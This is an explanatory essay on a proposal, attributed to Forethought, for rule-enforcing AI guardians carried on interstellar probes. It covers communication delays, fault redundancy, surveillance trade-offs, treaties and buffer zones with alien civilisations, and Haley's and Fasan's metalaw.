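Guardians would accept new rules from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote. They could also receive warnings about newly discovered ways to destroy the universe. But a vote among galaxies up to 100 million light-years from where the votes are counted would take at least 200 million years, half for the votes to arrive and half for the result to go out. If settlers expand at nearly light speed, most galaxies could never send their votes to the Milky Way, though some could still receive its decisions for a time.

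Guardians in different places would therefore apply different versions of the rules for long periods, and each would need a reliable way to recognise forged updates. If the discoverer of a danger had already caused vacuum decay, a warning would arrive too late to help anyone, because both travel at the speed of light. Forethought expects few updates, because a civilisation that waits for mature science should already know the main dangers when it launches.

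Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. On some cosmological theories, most lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction would be lived under surveillance. But residents of the same galaxy could still destroy one another, and nothing would prevent astronomical suffering. Contracts that relied on the guardians would also lapse. If dark energy weakens and the universe's expansion stops accelerating, the galaxies may never lose contact, in which case the guardians could never safely switch off.

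### Forethought's objections to its own plan

Forethought's first concern is that a bad set of rules could last indefinitely. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could block moral and social progress, while narrow or easily changed ones would leave loopholes. Forethought still thinks the plan may lock in little more than is needed to avoid disaster, since the alternatives include one AI making every important decision.

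*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them. The satellite network Intelsat began this way, under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Expiry would suit a body that drafted the guardians' rules within the Solar System, but would suit guardians in distant galaxies less well, because their rules would lapse wherever a renewal message could not reach.

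A reader commenting on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests testing the arrangements first by increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and looking for problems before each new increase. The reader estimates that about eight increases would give people their full share of a Dyson swarm around the Sun. Testing this way would expose many failures while everyone was still close enough to correct them, but not those that appear only across great distances.

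The second concern is that one fault could disable or corrupt every guardian at once. Using different designs would reduce this risk, but each extra design could have a fault of its own. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, independent of the others. With one design everywhere, there is a 1 per cent chance that every guardian is faulty. With ten designs, each in a tenth of the systems, it is practically certain that some will work, but there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one design is faulty. Using ten designs is therefore better if the harm stays local, but nearly ten times worse if a single unguarded system can destroy all the others.

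Engineers might avoid this choice by putting three designs in every system and requiring two to agree before any of them acts. If faults are independent, the chance that two or more designs are faulty is about 0.03 per cent. But designs from the same civilisation may share mistakes, and the three would have to stay in balance for billions of years.

Forethought also accepts that some people would find a future under surveillance less worth having. The guardian would probably have to watch every large industrial site, and even that might not be enough. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the Dyson swarm made from Mercury could supply enough energy in less than a ten-millionth of a second to accelerate a five-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of light speed. Someone could hide a launch among ordinary uses of power, so the guardian would have to watch the launchers themselves. Forethought would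 allow looser monitoring for lesser offences such as tax evasion.

Forethought would not trust any government today with such power, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI system will only enforce a narrow set of rules, and it would probably oppose the plan without such guarantees. Such a proof would be hard to produce, because it would have to cover how the system behaves over billions of years against opponents who may be as intelligent as it is. The danger that guardians are meant to prevent is also uncertain. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a mature civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. If no civilisation could, the case for guardians would depend mainly on the need to prevent racing and suffering.

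### When the other side is alien

The plan depends on controlling one place before the first launch, but alien probes would leave from somewhere else. By the time the two sides met, they might fill billions of galaxies, and no guardian from Earth would have a decisive advantage there. Stone concludes that a common enforcer would have to dominate the aliens or negotiate with them, and that shared norms would be harder to establish between species with no common history. Stone adds that aliens could cause a galaxy-destroying disaster however careful people were, and that a civilisation that stayed small would have little influence over them.

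Guardians could still help at a border by making Earth's settlers keep the promises made on their behalf. Neighbours would have less reason to trust a treaty if settlers might ignore the government that signed it. If neighbours can verify that guardians already prevent settlers from attacking, they have less to fear. The table lists four arrangements that might partly substitute for the common origin that settlers from Earth share.

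| Arrangement | What each side gives up | How it would notice a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Secrecy near the border | Its monitors report hidden weapons or go silent | It strengthens its defences and may end the agreement |
| Jointly built guardians | Sole control of the border galaxies | The guardians detect it on the spot | The guardians stop it |
| Buffer zone | The galaxies in the zone | Its telescopes or monitors detect settlers there | It removes them, or takes an equal area |
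| Self-binding before contact | The freedom to attack or break agreed rules later | It examines the other side's probes and watches what they do | It stops recognising the other side's claims |

Inspection works best close to the border. Telescopes there would see a galaxy 100 million light-years inside the other side's territory as it was 100 million years ago. Monitors could be placed closer to the galaxy, and would matter most if an attacker could hide its launches. A monitor inside the other side's territory can report a launch there before the attackers reach the border, because its signal travels faster than they do. To give 10,000 years' warning, the monitor would have to be about a million light-years inside the border if the attackers travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, and about ten million at 99.9 per cent. The other side might refuse to allow monitors because they could also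 find its weaknesses.

Joint guardians would respond faster, but each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. To address this, both sides could build the guardians from local materials to a published plan and inspect each other's work. This is more promising if both are technologically mature, since neither should then have tricks that the other cannot understand. The arrangement would still cover only the border at first, because the terms of a treaty made there would take time to travel home. In the earlier example of homes 3 billion light-years apart, terms agreed halfway between them would take another 1.5 billion conformal years to reach either home.

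An empty buffer zone between the two sides might seem simpler. The next table shows how much warning the zone would give if the defenders could see an attacking fleet leave the far side, and how many galaxies would have to stay empty. It uses the same example, with both sides expanding from now at 90 per cent of light speed.

| Width of zone (light-years) | Warning at 0.99 of light speed (conformal years) | Warning at 0.999 | Galaxies left empty | Share of both territories |
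|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 101,000 | 10,000 | 7 million | 0.04% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 70 million | 0.4% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 1 million | 700 million | 4% |

Even a wide zone would take up only a small share of the two territories, but an empty zone is hard to protect from theft. If someone settled in the middle of a zone 100 million light-years wide, the neighbours would not see the settlement for 50 million years, and their response would take at least as long to arrive. Settlers may need only about ten thousand years to establish themselves in a galaxy. A wider zone gives more warning of an attack but makes theft harder to police, so the two sides would still need monitors or joint guardians inside it.

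Self-binding means that a civilisation gives its probes rules for contact before it knows whom they will meet. The rules might forbid striking first and require the probes to stop at occupied galaxies. They would also authorise colonists at the border to make agreements, since the colonists could not get approval from home in time. Kokotajlo's warning about early commitments applies here, so the rules should be modest and leave room to negotiate. A promise to hold one's own galaxies and attack nobody else's is less likely than a demand for a particular share to clash with a stranger's promise.

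The other side would want proof. If it examined 300 probes chosen at random along the frontier and found the rules in all of them, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent lacked them. But a dishonest civilisation could choose which probes to show, and even 1 per cent of the probes might be enough for a surprise attack. Such a check is therefore most useful to a neighbour that could defend itself anyway and wants to know how far it can safely cut back on weapons.

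### Law between species

In 1956, the American space lawyer Andrew Haley coined the term metalaw for law that could apply between different intelligent species. His central rule was to treat others as they would want to be treated. Following the golden rule, and treating them as we would want to be treated, could be disastrous for a species with different needs, because an atmosphere that keeps humans alive might kill its members.

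The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan later drew up eleven rules of metalaw, which Robert Freitas, the designer of the 500-tonne replicator, discussed in the 1970s. Under these rules, species have equal rights, are each entitled to their own living space, may defend themselves, must avoid harming one another and must keep their agreements. No species has to obey a rule if doing so would amount to suicide.

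The right to living space would protect a young species from an expanding civilisation, but the rules don't specify how much space is enough. Haley's principle helps even less with empty galaxies, because each side may want all of them. Freitas also looked for a foundation in physics. Living things use energy to maintain order, and he proposed that intelligent beings should avoid increasing disorder where they can. This would count against burning stars to win a race, but a civilisation that used the stars efficiently could still claim them all.

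No authority enforces metalaw, so a species that broke it would face only whatever its neighbours could do, with the same delays as before. Metalaw is useful as a starting point for strangers who need to guess what the other side might accept. A ban on attacking settled worlds is a plausible guess, because a civilisation that can defend itself gives up little by accepting it.

### Civilisations that never meet

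Two civilisations that never make contact cannot inspect each other or build anything together. If one leaves space unsettled for the other's sake, it alone bears the loss. If it later settled that space after all, the other would never notice and could do nothing about it. For a follower of evidential decision theory, the only drawback of doing so is that it is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same.

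Leaving galaxies empty does nothing for a civilisation that will never enter the region Earth's probes could reach. Someone who wanted to cooperate with that civilisation would have to promote its values within our region, for example by preventing suffering in the galaxies that people settle. Leaving some galaxies empty could help a species that has not yet evolved, or neighbours that start expanding later and whose probes would otherwise find every galaxy taken. Avoiding experiments that might cause vacuum decay would also protect them, without giving up any territory.

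Earth's own settlers would be the main threat to such a policy. A reserve around a young planet may contain matter they could use, and the planet's future inhabitants cannot object. Guardians on the settlers' probes could detect and stop an intrusion, as they would for any other property. But a planet around a small star might take many billions of years to produce a civilisation. To protect it for that long, the guardians in its galaxy would have to keep running after the galaxies had lost contact with one another, when Forethought would prefer to switch them off.
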